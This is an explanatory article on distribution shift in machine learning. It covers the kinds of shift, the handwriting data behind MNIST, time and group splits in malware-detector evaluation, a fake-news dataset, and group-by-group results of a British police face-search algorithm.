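# Distribution shift: why models do worse in deployment than in testing, and why results fail to reproduce when the data change

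## What distribution shift is and why a test score can mislead

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The model is a rule, fitted to examples, that takes an input X (a patient's symptoms, a scanned digit, a customer's record) and predicts a label Y (ill or well, seven or one, leaving or staying). Developers usually collect one set of labelled examples and split it randomly into training data, which they use to fit the model, and test data, which they hold back. The model's published score is its performance on the test data. Deployment data come later and often have no labels when someone has to act on the prediction.

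The score predicts performance in deployment only if the training, test and deployment examples all come from the same joint distribution P(X,Y), which assigns a probability to every combination of input and label. A random split ensures this for the training and test data, but nothing ensures it for the deployment data. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines the problem as any difference between the joint distributions in training and deployment, and criticizes the field's lack of a standard name for it. The terms "dataset shift", "concept drift" and "changing environments" are still in use and can all mean the same thing.

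### What a held-out score estimates

Let L(Y, f(X)) be the loss when the model f predicts f(X) and the truth is Y; in the simplest case it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The expected loss then has two versions, one for each distribution:

$$R_{\text{train}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_{\text{train}}}\big[L(Y,f(X))\big]$$

$$R_{\text{dep}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_{\text{dep}}}\big[L(Y,f(X))\big]$$

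A held-out score is the average loss over n test examples. Because those examples come from the training distribution, the score is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on that distribution. It estimates the expected loss in deployment only if the two distributions are the same. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) state this condition explicitly in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, but practitioners tend to leave it out.

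Error bars on a test score do not account for distribution shift. An error rate of 1% on 10,000 test examples has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.2 percentage points, by the standard formula that *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) applies to digit recognition. That interval reflects only random variation in which examples were drawn for the test set. Ten times as many examples would make it about three times narrower, but it would still describe the error rate on the training distribution.

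Subtracting one expected loss from the other shows what the forecast leaves out:

$$R_{\text{dep}}(f)-R_{\text{train}}(f)=\sum_{x,y}L(y,f(x))\,\big[P_{\text{dep}}(x,y)-P_{\text{train}}(x,y)\big]$$

The difference is large when probability moves towards cases the model gets wrong. It is zero when probability moves between cases the model handles equally well, and negative when deployment is easier. So a shift in the data does not always reduce performance. Kellis makes this point in *Dataset Shift*, a lecture for a course on machine learning in healthcare, and also describes the opposite extreme. Every label is flipped at a second hospital, so a model that is perfect at the first is wrong about every patient at the second. No training score can rule this out without some assumption about how the two distributions relate. Theoretical work such as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept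 Shifts* (2026) therefore tries to bound the deployment error by the training error plus a measure of the shift.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

One can build the joint distribution by starting from the inputs and asking which label each one gets,

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X),$$

or by starting from the labels and asking which inputs come with each one,

$$P(X,Y)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

The usual vocabulary names the factor that moved. Take a music-streaming service that wants to predict which subscribers will leave, the running example in Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. To keep the arithmetic visible, suppose, with invented figures, that the model receives one fact about each customer: active or inactive. In the training period 10% of customers are inactive. Of the inactive, 60% leave; of the active, 5%. Overall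 10.5% leave. The model has learned both rates exactly and flags everyone who is inactive.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Customers listen less, and the inactive share rises to 55%. An inactive customer is no more likely to leave than before, so the overall leaving rate climbs to 35% only because more people are in the high-risk group.

Covariate shift can hurt a model in two ways even when the relation it learned still holds. First, ambiguous inputs can become more common. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example with a single numerical input whose values cluster around −2 and 2 in training but around −1 and 1 afterwards, while P(Y|X) stays the same. The less likely label occurs about once in 22,000 cases at x = 2 but about once in 150 at x = 1, so even the best possible model makes more errors after the shift. Second, the model may fit poorly in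 regions where training examples were scarce. Kellis notes that covariate shift would not harm a flexible enough model with unlimited training data covering every input that can occur in deployment. Real training sets are finite, however, and a straight line fitted to one end of a curve predicts poorly at the other end.

**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a price rise might double the number of subscribers who leave, while the new leavers had listened as little beforehand as earlier leavers had. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. For subscribers, that would mean they first decide to leave and then listen less, which is plausible for some customers but not others.

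**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), so the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, a rival service starts targeting heavy listeners, and active customers now leave at a rate of 25% instead of 5%. The relation the model learned is now false. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest of the three.

The categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. Label shift also changes P(Y|X). When the leaving rate doubles in the streaming example, Bayes' rule alone raises the risk for an inactive customer from 60% to 77%. The term "concept shift" is therefore more useful when reserved for changes that a new base rate cannot explain. The shifts also tend to occur together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought in 2012 that simultaneous changes in both factors were rarer than single ones, and too hard to solve. In *Drift Happens*, a study of portraits, product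 reviews and scientific abstracts spread over many years, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) write that the types rarely occur in isolation. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes criticism that neither covariate nor label shift alone is enough for common tasks, and analyses a combination of the two. The more recent view is a better starting point for judging a deployed model.

### Pipeline shift: the true value and the recorded value

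All three definitions assume that the model receives X directly, but in practice it receives X*, a recorded value that a chain of sensors, forms, databases and scripts produces from X. Leest and colleagues separate the process that generates customers and outcomes, P(X,Y), from the data pipeline that records X as X*, P(X*|X). Pipeline shift is a change in P(X*|X) while P(X,Y) stays the same.

Their example is a failed table join, the database step that uses an identifier to match each customer to their listening events. If the identifiers stop matching, the system finds no events, fills in zero, and records active customers as inactive in the model's input. Suppose this happens to a random half of all customers. The share recorded as inactive rises from 10% to 55%, the same as when customers really did listen less. But nobody's behaviour has changed, and 10.5% of customers still leave.

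The table shows how the same fixed model performs in each case. Accuracy is the share of customers classified correctly. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen customer who leaves gets a higher score than a randomly chosen customer who stays, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Situation | Recorded inactive | Leave overall | Leave, if recorded inactive | Leave, if recorded active | Accuracy | AUROC |
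|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training period | 10% | 10.5% | 60% | 5% | 91.5% | 0.76 |
| Covariate shift: customers listen less | 55% | 35.3% | 60% | 5% | 75.8% | 0.80 |
| Label shift: leavers double | 15.5% | 21% | 77% | 11% | 87.5% | 0.76 |
| Concept shift: rival courts active customers | 10% | 28.5% | 60% | 25% | 73.5% | 0.58 |
| Pipeline shift: join fails for half | 55% | 10.5% | 15% | 5% | 51% | 0.63 |

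The covariate shift and the failed join would look the same on a dashboard that tracks recorded activity. In both cases the model predicts that 35% of customers will leave, which is right for the covariate shift but more than three times too high for the failed join. Comparing predictions with outcomes after the failed join would show "inactive" customers leaving at 15%, down from 60%. As Leest and colleagues point out, this looks like concept shift, because P(Y|X*) has changed although P(Y|X) has not. A changed population may call for retraining the model, and a failed join for repairing the join. Methods that estimate performance without labels also depend on the correct diagnosis, since they usually assume one source of shift or the other.

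Pipeline shift can occur without a fault. When American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes, the same illness could appear in the record as a different input because, as Kellis notes, the codes do not map one to one. Labels also go through a recording step, so if doctors redefine diabetes, some patients' recorded labels change even though their bodies have not. Leest and colleagues set label recording aside, arguing that it affects only how one measures performance, but that effect matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a measured score.

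### The same test at a different prevalence

Label shift can make a prediction useless without changing the best-known measures of quality. For example, a diagnostic test might have 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the people who are ill) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of those who are well).

In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 1,000 patients include 200 who are ill and 800 who are well. The test flags 180 of the ill and, wrongly, 80 of the well. Of the 260 alarms, 180 are true: 69%. Now use the same test to screen a population in which 2% have the disease. Of 1,000 people 20 are ill and 980 are well. The test flags 18 of the ill and 98 of the well, so 18 alarms out of 116 are true, or about 16%. In general, with prevalence π,

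$$P(\text{ill}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Nothing about the test changed, and its accuracy is 90% in both places. (A rule that never raises an alarm would have an accuracy of 80% in the clinic and 98% in the screening programme, which says something about accuracy.)

Sensitivity and specificity stay the same here because a fixed model's output depends on the label only through the input. If ill people produce the same spread of inputs as before, they produce the same spread of outputs, and likewise for the well, as Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. But a screening programme may well find milder cases than a clinic does, in which case P(X|Y) has changed too, sensitivity probably drops, and 16% is optimistic.

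### What AUROC, calibration and thresholds register

Lipton and colleagues' argument about yes-or-no outputs also applies to scores. AUROC compares the scores of positive cases with those of negative cases. Pure label shift changes how many cases are in each group but not how the scores are distributed within it, so AUROC stays at 0.76 in the table when leavers double. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could halve every probability it reports without changing its AUROC.

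Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 60% of the customers to whom it gives a 60% chance of leaving will leave. Label shift breaks calibration, so a model that assigned a probability of 69% to each alarm in the clinic would be well calibrated there but badly wrong in the screening programme. Good calibration does not guarantee that a model is accurate or useful. Under the covariate shift in the table, both of the model's probabilities remain exactly right, but accuracy falls by almost 16 points because more customers now belong to a group whose behaviour is hard to predict. A model that gave every customer the same 10.5% chance of leaving would have been perfectly calibrated in the training period, but useless because it could not distinguish customers who were likely to leave from those who were not.

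A decision threshold is the score above which someone acts. Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy all depend on the threshold, and the right threshold depends on how common the outcome is. When Moreno-Torres and colleagues change the balance of two classes from 50:50 to 80:20, the boundary that minimises errors moves towards the rarer class, and a model that keeps the old boundary makes avoidable mistakes. After label shift, a model may therefore rank cases as well as before but still lead to wrong decisions.

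Accuracy can even rise when the data shift. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares validation and test accuracy on eight tasks with shifted data. Test accuracy was higher on six of them, by 63 points in one case, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have mistaken most of those shifts for improvements. The paper's explanation is that a test set can contain more of the majority classes.

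All these measures need labels, and a subscriber can be labeled only after enough time has passed to see whether they left. Monitoring the inputs does not require labels, but it cannot distinguish a change in customers from a failed data join. It would also miss the change in the concept-shift row, where recorded activity stays at 10%.

### Census workers, high-school students and MNIST

An early handwriting recognition competition shows the difference between the two expected losses with real data. After the 1990 census, the US Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wanted to know how well machines could read hand-printed characters. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist et al., 1992) reports that twenty-six organisations returned results. NIST had sent them training characters written by 2,100 Census field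 workers. The test characters came from forms that 500 high-school students filled in during class.

In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories, which had competed, recall the distress that followed. Many teams had measured error rates below 1% on held-out Census characters but did much worse on the official test. A human reader misread 1.6% of the digits, AT&T's four entries misread between 3.2% and 4.8%, and about half of all the systems misread 5% or more.

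NIST later trained a single classifier on each group's digits separately and tested it on both groups. Trained on Census workers' digits, it misread 1.7% of other Census workers' digits and 6.8% of the students'. Trained on the students' digits, it misread 3.8% of other students' digits and 3.5% of the Census workers'. The 1.7% error rate was a sound estimate for Census workers, but the rate for students was four times as high. The results from training on the students' digits suggest this happened because the students' handwriting covered most of the variation in the Census workers', but not the other way round.

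At least part of this was covariate shift. Students crossed their sevens far more often, which changed the inputs but not their correct labels. When Kodak added crossed sevens to its training data, its error rate fell from 4.7% to 4.1%. Part of it may have been pipeline shift. NIST used different programs to cut the characters out of the students' forms and the Census forms, and the Census program failed on a much larger fraction of characters. If it failed on the worst-written ones, the training set was missing its hardest examples. There was also selection among the writers, since 1,300 of the 3,400 field workers never returned the form. Wilkinson and colleagues offer these as possible explanations, and their experiments do not show how much each contributed.

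NIST seems to have wanted a hard test. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), it collected the students' writing as a challenging sample from a new population. But LeCun and colleagues used methods that adjusted a model's complexity to the training data, which made sense only if the test data came from the same distribution. So they remixed the two sources. They put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, then filled up each set with Census workers' digits. The result was MNIST (Modified NIST), for decades a standard benchmark of the field. It has 60,000 training digits and a test set that they cut to 10,000, half from each population. According to *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, no writer appears in both sets. Their best system had an error rate of 0.7%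 on the new test set.

An MNIST score therefore describes an even mixture of students and Census staff. Yadav and Bottou traced the digits back to their writers and found that the Census half is very clean and contributes little to the total error. A network with 0.8% errors on the whole test set could therefore have an error rate close to 1.6% on the students' digits. That higher rate matters because Wilkinson and colleagues thought the students' attitude was probably closer to that of the general public filling in a census form, and the Bureau needed to read the public's forms. In this respect, the mismatched test that upset the competitors was closer to deployment than the held-out scores they had trusted. By mixing the two groups, LeCun and colleagues made comparisons between algorithms fairer, but they removed the only score that had shown how well a system trained on Census staff's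 digits would read other people's.

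## Choosing test data that resemble deployment

The makers of MNIST wanted to compare algorithms fairly, and mixing writers at random let them do that. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model instead needs test data that differ from the training data in the same ways that the deployment data will. Creating such a test is mostly a matter of deciding what to keep out of the training set.

Malware detection, which labels programs as malicious (malware) or harmless (goodware), is a useful example. Published scores are often close to perfect, yet attackers keep rewriting their programs to get past detectors. AndroZoo, a public archive, holds millions of dated Android apps, so researchers can measure how much a score depends on the choice of test data.

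### Write down the conditions of use and check whether the data record them

The first step is to write down who will use the model, where, when and with what equipment. For an Android malware scanner, the description might be: "A security team will scan new uploads to Google Play for three months after training, and about one upload in ten will be malicious." The test apps should then be newer than the training apps, come from Google Play, cover three months and include about 10% malware.

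Equipment includes the software that prepares the input. Some malware detectors treat a program as a picture, turning each byte into a grey pixel and wrapping the bytes into rows of an arbitrary width. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, trained classifiers on images drawn at one width and tested them on the same collection drawn at another. Accuracy fell by about 20 points although the bytes were the same, so the shift came entirely from the pipeline.

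The second step is to find out which of these conditions the data record. Datasets often leave them out. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets commonly used to compare methods for tabular data. They judged that 53 could drift because the data were collected over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date. Without dates, a team cannot test on a later period and has to collect new data or admit that it has not tested for change over time.

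Even when test data are dated, the date may be the wrong one to use. An Android app can have the date its developer last built the code, the date it appeared in a store, and the date an outside service first received it. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) recommends the store date for modelling a store's apps, because it reflects what a scanner there would have encountered. Attackers can easily change the build date, and old malware often reappears years later. When Chow and colleagues used build dates to sample apps from 2014 to 2018, they got a different mix of malware from AndroZoo as it stood in 2019 than from AndroZoo in 2025. For malware published in 2023, dates from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus products, matched Google Play's upload dates no better than random later dates did.

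Windows programs have no central store, so choosing test data is harder. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) found only a third of their later test programs on VirusTotal, and many of the submission dates there fell after the dataset's own collection date. They used the timestamps inside the files instead and discarded the impossible ones. That was reasonable, but forged timestamps could still have put some programs in the wrong period.

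### Hold out whole periods and groups

Malware comes in families, groups of programs derived from the same code. A random split puts members of most families in both the training and test sets, whereas a deployed scanner also meets families that did not exist when its developers trained it. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
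2. Within each test period, the malware and goodware must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test set must match the share in actual use.

They tried the rules on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 10% were malware. Of the detectors they tested, DREBIN uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid models which functions call which others. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) and recall (another name for sensitivity, here the share of malware flagged):

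$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83 in ten-fold cross-validation, which randomly divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. When trained on data from 2014 and tested on data from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

The rule about matching dates prevents a less obvious error. Researchers have often combined old malware with new harmless apps because both are easy to download. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, trained the DREBIN detector on malware from 2010–2012 and harmless apps from 2018–2020. Its accuracy in cross-validation was 99%, compared with 92–95% when both classes came from the same years. Accuracy fell to 14% when they tested the model on old harmless apps and new malware. The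 model had learned to tell old apps from new ones. For example, it treated an advertising component that Google introduced in 2013 as a sign that an app was harmless.

The source of the data can create the same shortcut. Chow and colleagues took goodware from Google Play and malware from other stores, and DREBIN reached an F1 of 0.90. Its F1 fell to 0.08 when they swapped the sources in the test set. A random split doesn't reveal either problem because the shortcut works equally well in the training and test sets.

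A realistic test also limits the training labels to those the developer would have had on the training date. Antivirus companies may need months to recognise a new malicious file, so a researcher who downloads labels today knows more about last year's files than anyone did last year. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) measured the effect in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, using 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years. They retrained their detector every week and tested it on the following week's files. It caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5% when trained on the labels available at the time, but appeared to catch 91% when trained on labels from months later. The labels used for scoring should still be the best available now.

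A group split applies the same reasoning to people, hospitals or stores by putting all of a group's examples in either the training set or the test set. MNIST's makers split the data this way by writer. For malware, app stores are an obvious choice of group. In Chow and colleagues' experiments, DREBIN trained on Google Play apps had an F1 of 0.78 on other Google Play apps but only 0.27 on apps from other stores. They recommend reporting a separate score for each store, since a combined score depends on the share of apps from each store.

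### Remove near-duplicates

Splitting the data by date or group keeps many near-copies of training examples out of the test set, but may not keep out all of them. A model can get a near-copy right by remembering the training example. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test set reaches the model during training.

Benchmark makers usually look for duplicates by comparing file hashes, short fingerprints that change if any byte of the file changes. This misses some duplicates among malware images. Two Android apps that differ only in their version number have different file hashes, but their identical code produces the same image. Larson and Leach found no repeated file hashes in the MalNet-Tiny benchmark, yet 14.9% of the test images were pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image.

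They audited ten malware-image benchmarks for near-duplicates using a perceptual hash, a 64-bit fingerprint that changes only slightly when an image changes slightly. They counted two images as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most four bits. They then retrained classifiers on the seven benchmarks small enough to train on repeatedly, first with a random split and then with only one image from each group of near-duplicates. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copy rates come from each benchmark's own split where it has one, and the accuracies come from new splits.

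| Benchmark | Test images with a copy or near-copy in training | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, duplicates removed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 33% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.5 (not significant) |
| Dumpware10 | 14.6% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 1.3 (not significant) |
| AndroDex | 44.3% | 96.3% | 92.7% | 3.7 |
| Virus-MNIST | not measured | 92.3% | 87.1% | 5.3 |
| MaleVis | 50.6% | 96.4% | 90.3% | 6.1 |
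| MalNet-Tiny | 36.2% | 78.7% | 70.3% | 8.4 |
| MOTIF | not measured | 63.4% | 52.9% | 10.5 |

Removing duplicates also makes the training set smaller, which could lower accuracy by itself. Larson and Leach checked this by keeping the deduplicated test set unchanged and adding duplicates of the training images back into the training set. Accuracy hardly changed, so the drop came from removing test images that had copies in the training set.

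The only way to measure how much near-copies inflate a score is to retrain without them and compare the scores, because counting them is not enough. A third of Malimg's test images had a near-copy in training, but removing the copies lowered the score by only half a point because the classifier also got nearly all the other images right.

The audit also included a time split of MOTIF, a collection of Windows malware that records the month each program first appeared. The task is to name the program's family. Larson and Leach trained on programs that appeared up to January 2020 and tested on 299 that appeared between February 2020 and May 2021. For comparison, they made random splits with the same number of training and test programs from each family. Accuracy was 45.4% on the random splits and 20.6% on the time split.

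Larson and Leach say that the 25-point difference combines the effects of newer test programs and less leakage from training to test data. In the random splits, about 18% of the test images had a near-copy in training, compared with 2.3% in the time split.

A rough calculation can divide the 25-point gap between leakage and newer malware. In the audit's ordinary random splits, classifiers got at least 94% of the copied images right. If the same was true here, accuracy on images without copies was about 34%. Leakage would then explain around 11 points, and newer malware the other 14 or so. The leakage estimate is close to the 10.5-point drop on MOTIF when Larson and Leach removed duplicates and changed nothing else. This division is very approximate, because the two accuracies have margins of error of four to six points and the copied images may belong to easier families. A better experiment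 would remove near-duplicates from both kinds of split before comparing them.

### Match the class frequencies and fix the threshold

MaMaDroid's best published F1 was 0.99, but 86% of the apps in that test were malware. Estimates of the real share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 19% at the time of Pendlebury and colleagues' study, which used 10%.

The share of malware in the test set matters because F1 includes precision, which rises with prevalence, as in the earlier comparison of a clinic and a screening programme. Removing goodware from the test set therefore raises F1 without improving the detector.

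A good time split is of little use if the class frequencies are very unrealistic, because they can hide a model's failure over time. When Pendlebury and colleagues repeated their time split with 90% malware in both the training and test sets, DREBIN's F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.94 and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.96, almost as high as under cross-validation. But a rule that calls every app malware would score 0.95 on that test, since its precision would be 0.9 and its recall 1.

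A tester can correct the class frequencies by randomly dropping examples of the class that is too common. Chow and colleagues warn that the 10% figure may be out of date. When the true frequency is uncertain, it makes sense to report the score at both ends of the plausible range. The training set does not have to match the true frequencies. Training on a larger share of malware usually raises recall and lowers precision, which some users will want.

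Developers also have to choose the decision threshold and any other settings before the test, using validation data held out from the training data. In Pendlebury and colleagues' procedure, the validation data come from the end of the training period and contain a realistic share of malware, and the developer treats the test labels as unknown. Choosing the threshold that works best on the test set would give the model information that nobody will have in deployment.

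Ponte and colleagues trained 30 Windows malware detectors on programs from 2017 or earlier and first tested them on a random 10% of the same collection. Where a detector had an adjustable threshold, they set it to allow 1% false positives. They then kept the thresholds fixed and tested the detectors on programs dated from January 2019 to April 2022, grouped into four-month periods. They averaged the F1 scores across periods, weighting each period by its number of programs.

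The best detectors scored about the same on the random split. A decision-tree model using hand-designed features and MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, both had an F1 of 0.99. On the later programs, the tree model scored 0.78 and MalConv 0.52. An image-based classifier fell from 0.97 to 0.52. But the later programs also came from a different collection, so differences in how the programs were gathered and labelled may explain some of the decline. Scores also fluctuated between periods instead of falling steadily. The evidence for the detectors' ranking is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much time alone reduced their scores.

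### Hold out what you expect to change

A time split is not always the more demanding test, although one might think so from the malware example. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, September 2026) reports an exception in a popular fake-news dataset, which contains about 21,000 real articles from Reuters and 23,000 from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Papers that use the dataset often report accuracies of 99%, but the task is easy. A classifier that saw only each article's subject label, and none of its text, was right every time because real and fake articles never shared a subject label. In an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

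Removing the subject labels, the duplicates and the Reuters tags lowered F1 by only 1.2 points. Verma then split the cleaned articles in three ways: randomly, by date, and by topic. In the topic split, the test articles had different subject labels from the training articles. The table gives the results for the best of four simple classifiers based on word frequencies. Average precision summarises precision across all thresholds, so it measures how well the model ranks articles.

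| Split | Fake articles in test set | F1 | F1 with 46% fake articles | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| By date | 11% | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| By topic | 12% | 0.807 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.987 |

Splitting by date barely lowered F1, but splitting by topic lowered it by 18 points. Verma attributes most of that loss to the class frequencies and the threshold. When he resampled the test set so that 46% of the articles were fake again, F1 rose to 0.943, recovering about three quarters of the loss. When he kept the share of fake articles at 12% but chose the best possible threshold, F1 was 0.889.

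The change of topic still did substantial harm. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.6% of real articles under the random split and 5.5% under the topic split. If the error rates had stayed the same, the lower share of fake articles would have reduced F1 by less than two points. The large drop came from the combination of many more false alarms and a test set with more than seven real articles for every fake one.

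Under the topic split, average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.948. Verma uses this fall to measure the loss that class frequencies cannot explain, although average precision also depends on class frequencies. Most of the fall still seems to be a real loss of ranking ability, because the date split had almost the same share of fake articles as the topic split and its average precision was 0.996.

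The difference probably arose because the classifier had learned the publishers' writing styles. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays were signs of Reuters, and phrases such as "featured image" were signs of the flagged websites. These habits changed little over the two years that most of the articles cover, so a later test set was no harder. New topics were harder, but topic may not be the only cause, because the subject labels partly reflect the publication and the time of collection.

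Held-out data should differ from the training data in the same ways the developer expects deployment data to differ. A malware detector should usually be tested on samples newer than its training data, because attackers change their code. A fake-news detector meant for unfamiliar websites should be tested on websites absent from its training data, since its accuracy on later articles from the same publishers is weak evidence of how it will do elsewhere. If the developer expects several things to change, it is best to test each change separately and then all of them together.

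Validation data need to resemble deployment data too. Verma also trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on the topic split. Its F1 was 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics and 0.26 on the test topics, so a developer could not have predicted the low test score from the validation score.

### When a time split is too harsh and when a random split is right

Time splits can be harsher than real use. Pendlebury and colleagues trained their detectors once and tested them for two years, but a company that retrains every month would never use a model that old. The test period should be about as long as the model will run before the next retraining. An extended version of the framework, *TESSERACT* (2024), lets users choose a test period, such as the next three months. Its experiments show that retraining does not guarantee steady performance.

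Another drawback of a time split is that it keeps the newest data out of training. After the test, a developer normally trains the final model on all the data, including the test period. The measured score therefore comes from an earlier version of the model and is only a forecast of how the deployed version will perform.

The choice of dates is also somewhat arbitrary, and it can decide which method wins. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck". They trained detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next, and repeated this for four pairs of years. For each test year they calculated the area under time (AUT), a measure that Pendlebury and colleagues had introduced. If $f(x_k)$ is the F1 in month k and there are N months, then

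$$\text{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(x_k)+f(x_{k+1})}{2}.$$

This is roughly the average monthly F1, and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows three of the five detectors on the Transcendent dataset. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses DREBIN's features, and MalScan analyses the network of function calls in an app.

| Detector | Train 2014, test 2015 | Train 2015, test 2016 | Train 2016, test 2017 | Train 2017, test 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
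|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Anyone who tested only on 2018 data would have concluded that MalScan was the best of the three. In every other year it was the worst, by a wide margin in 2015 and 2016. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several time splits. Four results are too few for a reliable confidence interval, and MalScan's mean of 0.56 doesn't show that one year was quite unlike the others, so the individual results belong in the report too. Chow and colleagues surveyed 42 Android malware datasets and found that researchers had evaluated only seven of them on different time splits.

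Repeated time splits still cannot correct a biased dataset. On APIGraph, another dataset that satisfies Pendlebury and colleagues' three rules, DREBIN's mean over the same years was 0.88 instead of 0.72. The datasets differ in their dates, sources and the number of antivirus products that had to flag an app before it counted as malware. Almost all of APIGraph's goodware came from Google Play and most of its malware from a separate malware archive, so detectors may have been able to use the shortcut described earlier.

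Rubachev and colleagues found that the choice of split also affects comparisons outside security. On eight industrial datasets, covering problems such as loan defaults and delivery times, they compared three time splits with three random splits of the same size, training each model from 15 random starting points. The methods ranked differently on the time splits, where XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, lost some of its lead over neural networks. Random splits would have made the results look better, and also more certain, because scores generally varied less between starting points.

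A random split is appropriate when the labelled examples are a random sample of the population the model will be used on. Suppose a library has a million scanned pages, labels a random 5,000 of them and wants a model to label the rest. It should split the 5,000 at random, keeping near-identical pages on the same side of the split. Holding out the newest pages would measure how well the model handles pages newer than its training data, which the library doesn't need to know. Cross-validation would show how much the score depends on which pages are in the test set.

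Random splits are also useful for comparison when conditions will change. Pendlebury and colleagues accept cross-validation as an estimate of performance without drift, provided that the malware and goodware come from the same dates and the class frequencies are realistic. If a developer removes near-duplicates and uses the same training and test set sizes in both splits, the difference between the random-split and time-split scores gives a fair estimate of how much performance will fall over time.

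## Testing on other people, places and equipment

A model that does well on average can still do badly for some people, hospitals or cameras, just as the DREBIN malware detector did badly on apps from unfamiliar stores. Testers therefore need to score each group separately, with enough cases to tell a real gap from chance.

### A police face search, group by group

British police use an algorithm from the company Cognitec to compare pictures from CCTV, phones and doorbells with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran the tests and published the full results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It added a picture of each of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets)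 to about 180,000 real custody pictures, balanced by sex and ethnicity, and searched the collection with other pictures of the volunteers.

A search returns the most similar faces, each with a similarity score, and the police can discard faces that score below a threshold. The hit rate is the share of searches that find the right person when that person is in the collection. The false-positive rate is the share of searches that return somebody when the person is not in the collection. Without a threshold, the right picture came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so the algorithm did almost equally well for every group. With a threshold, results differed widely between groups. The intervals in the table are approximate and come from the published standard errors.

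| Group | Volunteers | Hit rate, threshold 0.8 | False-positive rate, threshold 0.8 | 95% interval | Hit rate, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 99.2% | 3.0% | 1.2–4.8% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 45 | 99.6% | 5.3% | 1.0–9.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 99.4% | 9.9% | 4.8–15.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 51 | 98.9% | 0.4% | 0–1.0% | 83.0% |
| White women | 82 | 98.6% | 0.1% | 0–0.3% | 92.1% |
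| White men | 86 | 98.8% | 0.0% | see below | 90.5% |
| Everyone, including other groups | 401 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 1.7–3.7% | 91.9% |

The false-positive rate for Black women was 3.7 times the average. Reporting results separately by sex and by ethnicity would have understated the gap, because the rate was 3.8% for all women and 5.5% for all Black volunteers. Anyone reporting an average should also report the worst group's result next to it and check combinations of characteristics where the sample allows.

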